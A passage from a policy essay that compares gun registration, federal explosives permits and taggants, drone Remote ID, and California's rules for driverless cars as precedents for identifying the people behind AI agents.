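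The Supreme Court upheld this version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). The defendants, who had unregistered hand grenades, argued that registration information might incriminate them in a future crime. The Court found this too speculative. It also held that prosecutors need not prove the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, since anyone would expect that "possession of hand grenades is not an innocent act".

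The rewrite works because it requires the seller to register the weapon before transferring it, and the seller does not incriminate himself by doing so. The equivalent for AI agents would be to require the provider to record the customer's identity before switching on the agent. British law took a different approach by requiring a car's keeper to name the driver, but that duty reveals only who was driving on a particular journey.

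Neither approach makes criminals register. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) analysed interviews with American prisoners. Of those who had a gun during their offence, 43 percent had got it on the street or from the underground market, and 25 percent from a relative or friend. Only 7 percent had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name. People who expect to commit crimes avoid putting their names on records, so a register mostly lists people who don't expect to. It can still help if a criminal's gun once belonged to one of those people.

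### Illinois and California

Illinois licenses gun owners but keeps no general list of which guns each cardholder has. Residents need a Firearm Owner's Identification card from the state police before they can own a gun or ammunition. Applicants under 21 need the consent of a parent or guardian, and the statute makes that adult liable for damages resulting from the applicant's use of firearms.

The Highland Park gunman was 19 when he applied for a firearm licence, and his father signed for him although the son had recently threatened violence. Investigators identified the son by tracing the rifle, and the licensing file showed that his father had vouched for him. In 2023 the father pleaded guilty to reckless conduct and was sentenced to 60 days in jail. The son was 21 by the time of the attack, so it is less clear that the father was still liable for damages.

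California records guns as well as people. Private sales there ordinarily go through a licensed dealer, who reports the buyer and the gun to the state. The state has kept these records for handguns for decades, but for rifles and shotguns only since 2014. It compares them with criminal and court records to list owners who have since lost the right to have a gun, and in recent years that list has included more than 20,000 people. ATF could not do this with dealers' books because it cannot search them by name.

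California's records have gaps too. After a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County in January 2023, a search of the state's system for a gun from the scene returned no results. An urgent ATF trace identified Huu Can Tran, and police matched his name to a registered vehicle. They found the vehicle the next day in Torrance, where Tran killed himself during a standoff.

### What the studies measure

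In *Relationship between licensing, registration, and other gun sales laws and the source state of crime guns*, Webster, Vernick and Hepburn (2001) used trace data from 25 American cities to find what share of each city's traced crime guns had come from dealers in the same state.

| State law | Cities | Average share of crime guns first sold in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | 5 | 33.7% |
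| One of the two | 7 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 13 | 84.2% |

The pattern suggests that criminals find it harder to get guns from local shops where the state both licenses buyers and registers guns, and that they bring guns in from elsewhere. This fits the finding that cities with more people living nearby in a neighbouring state without these laws had a smaller share of crime guns from within their own state. But the data cover 25 cities at one point in time, with only five in the strictest group, and those states may differ in other ways. The study shows where crime guns came from, but not whether police caught more offenders or fewer people died.

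Newer research focuses on deaths. Permit-to-purchase laws require buyers to get a licence before buying a gun, often by applying to the police in person. McCourt and colleagues (2020) used data from 1985 to 2017 to compare states that changed their laws with weighted combinations of states that did not. They estimated that Connecticut's 1995 law reduced gun homicides by about 28 percent and that Missouri's 2007 repeal raised them by about 47 percent. They did not find similar benefits in two states that required background checks without a licence. The Missouri estimate includes the years after 2014, when killings in St Louis rose sharply, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the repeal.

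If permits do reduce homicides, they may do so even without better records, because officials turn some buyers away and others never apply. These results are therefore better evidence for licensing than for registration.

### Canada's long-gun register

Canada tried to register every ordinary rifle and shotgun. Parliament passed the law in 1995 and gave owners until 2003 to comply. The government had predicted a cost of about C$2 million after fees. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the Justice Department expected the whole firearms programme to cost more than C$1 billion by 2005, against C$140 million in fees. The C$1 billion included licensing owners, which Canada kept. The police later estimated that ending long-gun registration would save less than C$4 million a year, so most of the waste came from setting up the programme.

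The register eventually listed about seven million long guns. Nobody knew how many long guns Canadians owned, so estimates of compliance depended on the estimated total. In 2006 the Auditor General found that the officials in charge did not know how many of their records were wrong or incomplete. That year a new Conservative government granted an amnesty to owners who had not registered their guns, and it kept renewing the amnesty.

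Canadian police consulted the firearms database thousands of times a day, though critics pointed out that police computers made many of these queries automatically during unrelated checks. A 2005 case from Mayerthorpe, Alberta, better illustrates the database's value. After a man killed four police officers and then himself, investigators found a rifle registered to the grandfather of a local man, Shawn Hennessey. Hennessey and his brother-in-law later pleaded guilty to manslaughter for helping the killer. An American-style trace would probably have ended with the rifle's first buyer.

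Parliament abolished the register in 2012 and ordered officials to destroy the data. Quebec sued to keep its share, lost five to four in the Supreme Court of Canada, and later set up its own register. Since 2022 Canadian gun shops have had to keep sales records for at least 20 years, which brings Canada closer to the American system.

Langmann (2012) found no effect of Canadian gun laws on homicide between 1974 and 2008, though other researchers have disputed this. Even if Langmann is right, police can use a register to identify the owner of a rifle they have found. Canada published very little information on how often this happened.

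### Gun owners' objections

Gun owners' main fear is that a list of owners would make their guns easy to confiscate. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, treats handgun registration as part of a long-term plan for a national handgun ban. The fear has some basis. In 1991 New York City banned certain rifles and used its registration records to contact their owners. Canada banned about 1,500 models in 2020, and officials could more easily identify the owners of models that were still registered.

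Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, replies that four provisions of federal law already forbid a national register and that ATF cannot search its dealer records by name. The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling that Americans have a right to keep a handgun at home also rules out the most sweeping confiscation. These points seem to answer fears about dealers' records well, but they seem less convincing against fears about registers in general, because a later legislature can repeal a statute and the list will already exist.

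Privacy is a more immediate concern. In 2022 California's justice department accidentally published personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied to carry concealed guns. Such a leak can tell burglars where to find guns. Governments can restrict who searches a register, as they do with number plates, but those restrictions do not prevent accidental publication.

A 2019 survey found that 62 percent of Americans favoured a national gun register, according to Giffords, a gun-control group. In a 2001 poll, 70 percent wrongly believed that one already existed.

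ATF is now considering giving up some of its ability to trace guns, partly to reassure owners. In May 2026 it proposed letting dealers discard most records after 20 or 30 years, and said it would do the same with the records it holds from closed dealers. It argues that old records matter less each year. In fiscal year 2024, however, 49,920 successful traces, about 11 percent of the total, relied on records more than 20 years old, and 29,377 relied on records more than 30 years old. A 30-year limit would therefore preserve many traces that a 20-year limit would lose. Parsons notes that ATF began requiring dealers to keep records permanently only four years earlier, partly because electronic storage had become cheap. Knighton (2026) reports in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts* that a House hearing in November then examined the agency's record-keeping and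 its risks to privacy.

### Liability after a trace

Finding Ms Pruitt's name does not make her liable for the shooting in Toledo. Federal law has no equivalent of the Massachusetts presumption that a car's registered owner is responsible for the driver. If she sold the pistol lawfully, she has probably done nothing wrong. Prosecutors could charge her if she lied on the form or knowingly sold to someone legally barred from having a gun. To win damages, a victim would ordinarily have to prove that Ms Pruitt's carelessness led to the shooting.

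The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over a criminal's use of a gun. Its exceptions include some claims over defective guns, claims against sellers who supply someone they should know is dangerous, and claims against companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns.

Two Milwaukee police officers won under these exceptions. In 2009 a teenager shot them with a pistol that a straw buyer had got for him at Badger Guns. They argued that the clerk had ignored obvious signs of a straw purchase, and in 2015 a jury awarded them nearly $6 million. The parties later settled for $1 million.

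In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged its broader claim that American manufacturers had helped dealers supply Mexican cartels. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and the manufacturers' knowledge that some dealers break the law was not enough.

Victims can rarely use a trace as evidence either. Budget provisions known as the Tiahrt amendments largely prevent ATF from releasing trace data outside law enforcement and make the data inadmissible in most civil lawsuits. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, has asked ATF to remind police of these limits on its trace request forms. An injured person in Toledo may therefore have to wait for a prosecution to learn where the pistol came from, whereas the injured pedestrian in Worcester could get the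 car owner's address through her lawyer.

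## Federal explosives permits and marked explosives

A farmer who wants dynamite to clear tree stumps needs a federal permit, unlike a deer hunter buying a rifle. Businesses that make, import or sell explosives need a licence, and people who only use them need a permit. With a few exemptions, nobody in the United States may receive explosives without one or the other.

This rule dates from May 2003. Before then, people needed a permit only if they bought or moved explosives across state lines. Someone buying in their home state signed a form saying they were not a felon, a fugitive or otherwise barred, and nobody ran a background check. ATF's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003) describes this as an "honor system". Senator Herb Kohl complained that in some states it was easier to get enough explosives to take down a house than to get a fishing licence. Congress changed this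 with the Safe Explosives Act, fourteen months after the attacks of September 2001.

The Act created a "limited permit" for occasional users. It costs $25 for the first year and $12 for each renewal, and allows up to six deliveries a year from sellers in the holder's own state. Anyone who needs more deliveries or buys from another state must get a user permit, which costs $100 for three years.

Hardly anyone has a limited permit. ATF counted 20 in fiscal year 2025, down from 50 three years earlier, compared with 5,576 user permits. A user permit costs only about $50 more over three years, and many occasional users probably hire a blasting contractor who already has one.

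### A quarry applies for a permit

Suppose a firm opens a quarry in Missouri and applies for a user permit because it expects to blast every week. Its president, Ms Lindqvist, decides which explosives the firm buys and where it keeps them. The quarry manager, Mr Ortega, sets the rules for using them. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a responsible person as an individual with the power to direct an applicant's management and policies on explosives. Ms Lindqvist and Mr Ortega both have that power, so the firm lists them as responsible persons. It does not list its accountant, who has no such power.

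The firm sends ATF a photograph, fingerprints and personal details for Lindqvist and Ortega. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses and Permits* also requires a separate form for each employee who will possess explosives, in this case three blasters and a storekeeper. These employees do not have to supply fingerprints.

ATF then checks all six people. Federal law bars anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with certain mental-health commitments, most foreigners without permanent residence, people dishonourably discharged from the military and people who have renounced American citizenship. The firm can also run its own checks, but ATF will not accept them as a substitute.

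Each person who passes gets a letter of clearance. If one of the blasters has an old felony conviction for burglary, ATF will not issue the permit until the firm shows that it has removed or reassigned him. According to ATF's *Background checks and clearances*, he has 45 days to challenge the finding, for example by showing that the conviction belongs to somebody else. Once the firm has its permit, it must act immediately if ATF finds that a manager or employee is barred.

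An inspector also visits the quarry to look at its magazine, the secure building or container where it will keep the explosives. ATF has 90 days to decide on the application. After that, the firm must report any change in its responsible persons or cleared employees within 30 days.

This gives the government much more information about the firm than a vehicle registry would. The registration for one of the quarry's trucks may show only the company's name, while the explosives file shows who sets the company's policy and which employees handle the material. If police find one of the quarry's cartridges in a bomb, they can start by interviewing six people. The file does not show that any of the six did anything wrong, and it will mislead police if the firm never reported that Ortega left last spring.

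The checks have often been slow. In the Act's early years, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that 31 percent of the employee clearances it reviewed were still pending, after an average of 299 days. ATF had also failed to finish investigating almost 300 people whom the FBI's background check system had flagged. The Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME) complains that ATF still processes applications by hand and can take up to six months. IME wants ATF to accept electronic forms, as it already does for gun licences.

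### From delivery to blast

Before a quarry receives its first delivery, it gives the seller a certified copy of its permit, a statement of how it will use the explosives, and a list of employees who may accept them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct of Business or Operations*, the seller may not hand explosives to an employee who is not on the list, and must check the identity document of the employee who accepts them. If an outside haulier makes the delivery, the seller checks the driver's licence and records the driver's name and employer.

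Federal law also requires the seller to record the name, date and place of birth, and home address of the person who arranged the purchase for the company. So the sale record, too, identifies a person as well as the company.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records and Reports* requires the quarry to keep its own records. By the end of the business day after a delivery, the quarry must record what arrived, who made it, who supplied it and its identifying marks. It keeps a daily tally of how much enters, leaves and remains in each magazine. It must also count its whole stock at least once a year. It keeps these records for five years.

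Tracking is probably weakest over the last few hundred yards, between the magazine and the rock face. The daily tally lists quantities by brand but doesn't name the blaster who took them. If a blaster takes forty cartridges from the magazine, loads thirty-eight and takes two home, the tally still balances.

Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock must tell ATF and the local authorities within 24 hours. The 2002 Act made it a felony for a licence or permit holder not to do so. The deadline runs from discovery, so a firm that seldom counts its explosives can report a theft months after it happened and still comply. The daily tally makes this less likely, but only if somebody checks the magazine instead of copying the previous day's total.

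### Inspections and thefts

There were 8,955 active licences and permits in fiscal year 2025, and ATF carried out 3,304 compliance inspections. At that rate, it would inspect the average holder about once every two years and eight months, which fits its general aim of inspecting every holder at least once every three years. The comparable interval for gun licensees is about fifteen years, mostly because there are fourteen times as many of them.

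Inspectors found no violations in 83 percent of the explosives inspections. The three most common citations were for problems with the daily tally (703), unlawful storage (90), and failing to report a change of responsible person or cleared employee on time (46). The late reports mean that some firms let the list of names go out of date, even in a small and closely watched industry.

ATF refused only two of the 920 applications it inspected that year. Another 195 applicants gave up or withdrew, perhaps including some who expected to fail. Inspectors recommended revoking six existing licences or permits. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the screening achieves, because few people with a serious criminal record are likely to send the government their fingerprints, and so a permit system that worked well would also refuse very few applicants. The figures also leave out employees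 whom ATF barred without refusing their employer's application.

ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* counts six thefts and 114 losses of explosives among licence and permit holders in 2025. Firms usually attributed losses to bad paperwork or to explosives they could not retrieve after a misfire. Each incident counts once, regardless of how much was missing. By the end of the reporting period, firms had accounted for all the missing explosives in 12 of the 120 cases and for some of them in one more.

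Six thefts is a small number for a country that used nearly 3.2 billion pounds of explosives in 2022, according to ATF, but it includes only thefts that somebody noticed and reported. The count is also a poor measure of thefts from government stores, because public agencies can receive explosives without a permit and the armed forces have no duty to report thefts to ATF. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined state and local stores. Its report *Thefts of Explosives from State and Local Government Storage Facilities* (2005) found few thefts but warned that agencies might be underreporting them.

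### Maker's marks

American manufacturers must mark explosives with their name and the place, date and shift of manufacture. They must put the marks on each cartridge or bag and on the outer packaging, and may use a code if ATF approves it. For blasting caps, which set off the main charge, they need to mark only the packaging, so a loose cap may carry no mark.

A theft in Louisville, Kentucky, shows the codes in use. On 1 April 2026, workers at a construction site found that someone had broken into their explosives magazine, as WDRB (2026) reported. About 438 pounds were missing. The workers reported the theft, and ATF and local police recovered everything within 24 hours and arrested two people. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Kentucky's *Two Charged by Federal Complaint for Stealing Explosive Material* lists the stolen cartridges by brand and date code. One code, 14JA26J1,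 appears to mean 14 January 2026. (The press release dates the theft to March 2025, which must be a slip if that reading is right.)

Prosecutors say both defendants have felony convictions and could not lawfully possess explosives. A background check would have stopped them from buying explosives, but not from breaking a lock to steal them. Police found the stolen explosives by acting on a tip, not by using the codes. The codes are more useful for showing that a cartridge found in someone's house is one of those missing from a particular magazine.

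The marks identify a batch rather than a single cartridge, so they may not lead police to one sale as a gun's serial number does. If someone finds a stick of explosive in a ditch, police can take its code to the manufacturer, whose sales records show which customers bought from that batch. There may be a dozen, and police must then ask each one whether anything is missing.

European rules are stricter. Directive 2008/43/EC requires a unique code, readable by both people and scanners, on each explosive item or its smallest package. Individual detonators need codes too. Companies must be able to establish who has any item at any time, and must keep the records for ten years. They must also give the authorities the name of someone who can answer questions outside business hours.

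The rules were meant to apply from April 2012. Industry needed more time to build and test the computer systems, so the EU postponed the marking rules to 2013 and the record-keeping rules to 2015. Scanning every item is a burden for a small quarry, although the same scans can help it manage its stock. Explosives pumped from a truck straight into a blast hole are exempt because there is no package to mark.

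### Taggants

Printed codes rarely survive an explosion. Identification taggants are tiny particles that a manufacturer mixes into the explosive so that investigators can recover some of them from the debris. In the 1970s, the American company 3M developed a taggant in the form of a plastic chip with coloured layers, and the order of the colours identified the batch.

The U.S. Code bans plastic explosives that lack a detection agent, a chemical that makes a bomb easier to find before it goes off. Manufacturers choose from a short list of these chemicals, so finding one does not reveal who made the explosive.

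American manufacturers tried identification taggants in some of their products in the late 1970s. In May 1979 a bomb in a truck killed Nathan Allen, a Maryland steelworker. Investigators recovered taggants and used them to trace the explosive's batch to a dealer in West Virginia, whose records included a purchase by James McFillin. A jury convicted McFillin. The case is good evidence that the method can work, but the taggants identified only the batch, and investigators needed the dealer's records to find the buyer.

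Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its scientific advisory body, whether to make taggants compulsory. In *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), the office concluded that taggants would probably help against most bombers, though not the most capable ones. It estimated that a national programme would cost about $45 million a year. It was more worried about safety, because laboratory tests had found signs that taggants reacted with one type of gunpowder and one explosive used in boosters. The office thought researchers would have to resolve this before the government could require tagging. Congress soon stopped funding the programme.

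In 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress ordered a new study of marking explosives. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the resulting report, *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings*, in 1998. The report advised against requiring identification taggants for the time being and called for more research. It also recommended tighter and more uniform controls on buyers, and Congress enacted roughly that in 2002. A companion report on black and smokeless powders also advised against tagging them unless the threat grew.

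Switzerland has required manufacturers to put identification taggants in explosives since 1980, and Swiss police have reported solving a larger share of bombings when they found taggants than when they did not. This comparison may overstate how much taggants help, because a bomb containing them was made from a commercial product that somebody had to buy or steal, which gives police more leads than a home-made mixture would.

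Manufacturers have objected to tagging mainly on safety grounds. They pointed to a 1979 explosion at an Arkansas plant that was handling tagged material, though that alone did not prove that the taggants caused it. Supporters reply that Switzerland's long experience shows tagging can be done safely, at least for the products made there. American manufacturers make a wider range of products and would need to test each one.

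Contamination is a stronger objection to tagging explosives. Most American explosives are used to break rock, and some of that rock becomes gravel and concrete. If quarries used tagged explosives for decades, an investigator sifting through a bombed building might find taggants from the blasting that produced the stone in its foundations. Regulators could limit this by tagging packaged cartridges and exempting the bulk products that make up most of the tonnage. This would also lower the cost, but it would give bombers a reason to prefer the exempt products.

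Opponents add that taggants in stolen explosives lead only to the firm that lost them. That objection seems weak, because knowing which magazine a thief robbed, and roughly when, gives police a place to start, especially if the firm reported the theft within 24 hours.

Few American bombers seem to use the products that would contain taggants, which is the better argument against making them compulsory. Between 2021 and 2025, police and fire investigators recorded the main explosive material in ATF's database for 1,076 explosions, some of them accidents. Dynamite, blasting agents, cast explosives, detonating cord and commercial liquid explosives together accounted for 11, and fireworks for 362. In another 415 cases the material was unknown or did not apply, and taggants might have identified some of those. Even so, these figures make the 1998 committee's caution look reasonable.

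### Materials outside the permit system

Many of the materials in those explosions need no federal explosives permit. The U.S. Code exempts small arms ammunition and its components, and up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder for use in antique guns and similar devices. Consumer fireworks are also exempt. Congress made these exceptions for hunters, hobbyists and families celebrating the Fourth of July, who vastly outnumber quarry companies. Requiring fingerprints from all of them would expand the system from about nine thousand holders to many millions.

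People can make some explosives at home from products with ordinary household, farm or industrial uses, and the sellers don't think of these sales as sales of explosives. Making or possessing the finished explosive may well be a crime, but the permit file contains nothing that would lead police to the maker. The European Union tries to narrow this gap by restricting public sales of certain chemicals and requiring sellers to report suspicious purchases.

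There are few bombings with commercial high explosives, probably in part because permits, locks and record-keeping deter people from using them, and in part because bombers would have chosen something easier to get anyway. A permit system controls only the products it covers, and by keeping criminals away from those, it may push some of them towards other products.

### Who pays for blasting damage

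The permit identifies and screens the people behind a quarry's explosives, but it does not determine who pays when a blast damages a neighbour's house. The federal explosives statute deals mainly with permission, records and crimes. Compensation is governed by tort law, the rules on civil claims for injury and damage, which is mostly state law.

Most American states hold blasters strictly liable. New York adopted this rule for shock damage in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969). Contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn had set off 194 sticks of dynamite about 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. The garage's owner offered no proof that they had been careless, and New York's highest court held that he didn't need any, abandoning a rule it had followed since 1893. The court reasoned that someone who chooses to blast should pay for the damage, however careful they were.

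The Missouri quarry's neighbours would sue the company, which they could identify without ATF's file because they could hear where the blast came from. Lindqvist would not owe them money just because her fingerprints are in the file. If a thief used the quarry's explosives in another town, the file and the maker's marks might lead police back to the quarry, but the victims would probably still have to show that the company had stored its explosives carelessly.

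## Naming someone for drones and driverless cars

A quarry's permit file is useful to police because someone has to take the explosives out of storage and set them off. Drones and driverless cars can cause harm with nobody aboard. A drone's pilot may be half a mile away, and a driverless taxi may make a turn that no human chose. Lawmakers have already had to decide whose name to record for these machines, so the rules for them are the closest working precedents for AI agents.

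### The American drone register

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, opened an online register for small drones. Part 48 of its regulations covers drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds and less than 55. The owner gives a name, address, email address and phone number, pays $5 for three years' registration, and marks the registration number on the outside of the drone. Someone who flies only for fun gets one number for all their drones. People who fly for work must register each drone separately. According to the law firm Rupprecht Law, this includes drones that weigh less than 0.55 pounds.

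The FAA does not judge applicants. A buyer can register in a few minutes with a payment card, so this is registration in Friedman's sense, with almost no element of licensing. (People who fly for work also need a pilot's certificate, which is a licence.)

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, argued that the FAA had no power to make people like him register, because a 2012 statute barred it from making any rule about model aircraft. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed and struck down the registration rule as it applied to hobbyists. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, accepted that registration might make flying safer but thought the FAA would have to ask Congress for the power. The FAA offered refunds of the $5 fee. Congress restored the rule that December, almost seven months after the ruling.

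The drone register, like the register of silencers, failed in court because of the statute behind it, and nobody had to show that it worked badly.

### What Remote ID broadcasts

Because nobody can read a number off a drone 300 feet up, the FAA required most drones to transmit their identity by radio while they fly, in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The agency calls this system, Remote ID, a "digital license plate". According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the rules in Part 89 apply to anyone flying a drone that is registered or required to be.

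Most new drones have Remote ID built in. About once a second, the drone broadcasts an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and whether it is in an emergency. It also broadcasts the position of the pilot's controller. The identifier is either the drone's serial number or a temporary session ID. A drone with built-in Remote ID must be unable to take off if the equipment is not working.

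Owners of older and home-made drones can attach a small broadcast module instead. It transmits its own serial number and the drone's takeoff location, because it cannot track the pilot's location. A hobbyist can move one module between several drones, much as a Massachusetts driver can move plates to the next car. Pilots may also fly without Remote ID at FAA-approved sites, most of which belong to model-aircraft clubs and schools.

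The signals travel by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive them. The FAA first proposed that drones also report their position over the internet, which would have let people follow flights from much farther away, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule.

Suppose a drone hovers outside a flat in Denver and appears to be filming through the window. The tenant, Mr Abara, opens a phone app that shows the drone's serial number and the pilot's location, a car park two streets away, but not the pilot's name. The FAA keeps the names in a non-public register and shares them with police and security agencies. To get the name, Abara has to persuade the police to ask for it.

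If the police arrive quickly, they may not need the register, because they can walk to the car park and talk to whoever is holding the controller. A number plate doesn't lead them to the driver in this way. The register becomes important once the pilot has gone home, but it is useful only if somebody saved the drone's serial number. To get that number, someone has to receive the drone's Bluetooth signal deliberately, whereas a passer-by may happen to remember part of a number plate.

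Even a saved number identifies only the owner, and the federal drone rules contain no presumption like the Massachusetts one for cars. If the owner says a cousin had borrowed the drone that afternoon, Abara would have to prove otherwise.

Drone pilots complain that an angry stranger can use the broadcast, the part of the system that works best, to find them, and some have argued that it amounts to surveillance. Tyler Brennan, who owned the drone-racing shop RaceDayQuads, sued, arguing that the rule allowed constant tracking without a warrant. The appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022). It reasoned that people generally fly drones in public view and so cannot reasonably expect their location during a flight to be private. It left room for a later case if officials misused stored data, which is similar to what the Massachusetts court said about large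 networks of plate cameras.

Keeping names from the public seems a sensible compromise for drones, since the broadcast already reveals where the pilot is standing. It works less well for victims. Abara could get the name behind a number plate through a lawyer's request, but for a drone he depends on a police officer who may have more urgent calls.

### How police use it

Police could do little with Remote ID when it began. After manufacturers and pilots asked for more time, the FAA was lenient about violations until 16 March 2024, DroneLife reported. Three months later, *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. Organisations representing police told GAO that the FAA had not sent them information on how to use it.

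GAO also found that the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were each building software to give police easier access to Remote ID information, but neither had said when it would be ready, according to StateScoop's *For unauthorized drone investigations, law enforcement needs help with ‘remote ID’*. GAO recommended that the FAA write guidance for police and set a timetable for its software. GAO also questioned whether Wi-Fi and Bluetooth would be good enough for commercial drone operations, and wanted the FAA to look for a way to provide drone locations over a network in real time, which is roughly what the FAA had dropped from the rule.

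Later in 2024, when people in New Jersey and nearby states reported hundreds of mysterious drones, local police still could not look up registrations themselves. The FAA told Fox News that it was "working on developing" such access. In June 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give state and local police automated, real-time access to the personal details linked to Remote ID signals, as far as the law allowed.

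The delay matters because a register that police cannot search during an incident is little help against a pilot who will leave in ten minutes. It would matter even more for AI agents, which can finish a task and disappear in seconds.

A missing Remote ID signal is also harder to interpret than a missing plate. A police officer can see that a car has no plate and stop it for that reason alone. If a phone picks up no signal from a drone, the pilot may have disabled the equipment, but the drone may also be out of range, at an approved site or light enough to be exempt. People who use drones to smuggle drugs into prisons are probably among the most likely to disable the equipment.

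### A traffic stop with nobody to ticket

In September 2025 a police officer in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver, according to Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*. The San Bruno police later joked that their citation books had no box for a robot. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company.

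The car's plate was enough to identify Waymo, but California wrote its rules on moving violations, such as speeding and illegal turns, for human drivers. According to the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, police could cite a driverless car only for parking.

Parking tickets worked because the license plate identifies the car's owner, who is responsible for them. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, as Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. They cost the company $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo paid nothing for how its cars drove, because the law did not make the owner answerable for driving violations.

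### California's notices of noncompliance

California passed AB 1777 in 2024 to close this gap. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer, which the law defines as the company that fitted the driving system. A notice about one of Waymo's Jaguars therefore goes to Waymo, not Jaguar.

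Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, the notice must give the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's plate number. It applies only when the automated system was engaged. The officer has to confirm this on the form because some driverless cars have a steering wheel, so a person may have been driving.

According to *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), an officer at a traffic stop may tell the driverless car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept, a location the company must describe in a plan it writes for emergency services. If a company employee comes to the scene, the officer can give them the notice instead.

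The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the form for priority review, the limit is 24 hours. An officer who sees a violation but does not stop the car sends copies to both the company and the DMV.

After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. This is a weakness, but a company that hid a notice would be taking a large risk, because the officer also knows about it and the DMV can suspend or revoke the company's permit for failing to report. The DMV can also demand sensor data and video from the stop, which give it much better evidence than it would have about a human driver's U-turn.

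A notice carries no fine under the statute or the DMV's rules. It creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that when the governor signed AB 1777, critics objected that it did not say what would happen to a company that received a notice. That objection still seems right for a single illegal U-turn, since a human driver would be fined.

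The notices are more useful in bulk. The bill's supporters expected the DMV to use them to track safety and adjust companies' permits (California Assembly Democratic Caucus, 2024). If a thousand Waymo cars each make an illegal turn, the cause is probably in software that Waymo can change, whereas a thousand human drivers who did the same would probably have little in common. The DMV also knows whom to ask about the Waymo cars. Errors by a thousand copies of one AI agent would probably share a cause too, but a regulator could see the pattern only if every report reached one place under one name.

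### What a company does to get a permit

The notices depend on a permit system that identifies the company before any of its cars carries a passenger. A company must apply to the DMV under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, and pay a $3,275 fee.

For ordinary cars, the company must first test for 50,000 miles on public roads. It must also submit a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe. It gives local authorities a representative's name, phone number, address and email address, and tells the DMV within ten business days if those details change. The people who complete its plans and reports sign them under penalty of perjury.

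Several of the conditions cover what happens after a crash. The company must show that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The car must be able to display or transfer the owner's or operator's details, as human drivers do when they exchange details. It must also record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. A pedestrian hit by a permitted driverless car is therefore in a stronger position than the woman in Worcester, because she knows which company to pursue, the company has shown that it can pay, and a recording exists.

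Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits, for instance around a fire, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A name on a register would be no use for this, because officials need to reach someone who can control the cars.

### The freeway restriction on Waymo

The DMV used its permit powers against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

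On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It restricted both of the company's permits, for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), although California had no authority over those rides.

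Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, so the case is a useful test of what a permit adds to a license plate. Plates would have told the DMV whose cars were in the construction zone, and a road worker hit by one of the cars could have used them to sue. Since nobody was hurt, nobody had a claim. The DMV could still act because Waymo needed its permission to operate, and it did so six days after the first incident.

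California's DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it suspends a permit. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose restrictions at once, such as reducing the fleet, cutting hours, limiting the cars to certain roads, or requiring a human test driver in the car. The company may ask for a hearing within five days and must get one within 21 days of asking, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime. A DMV spokesman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an imminent hazard because its cars kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment.

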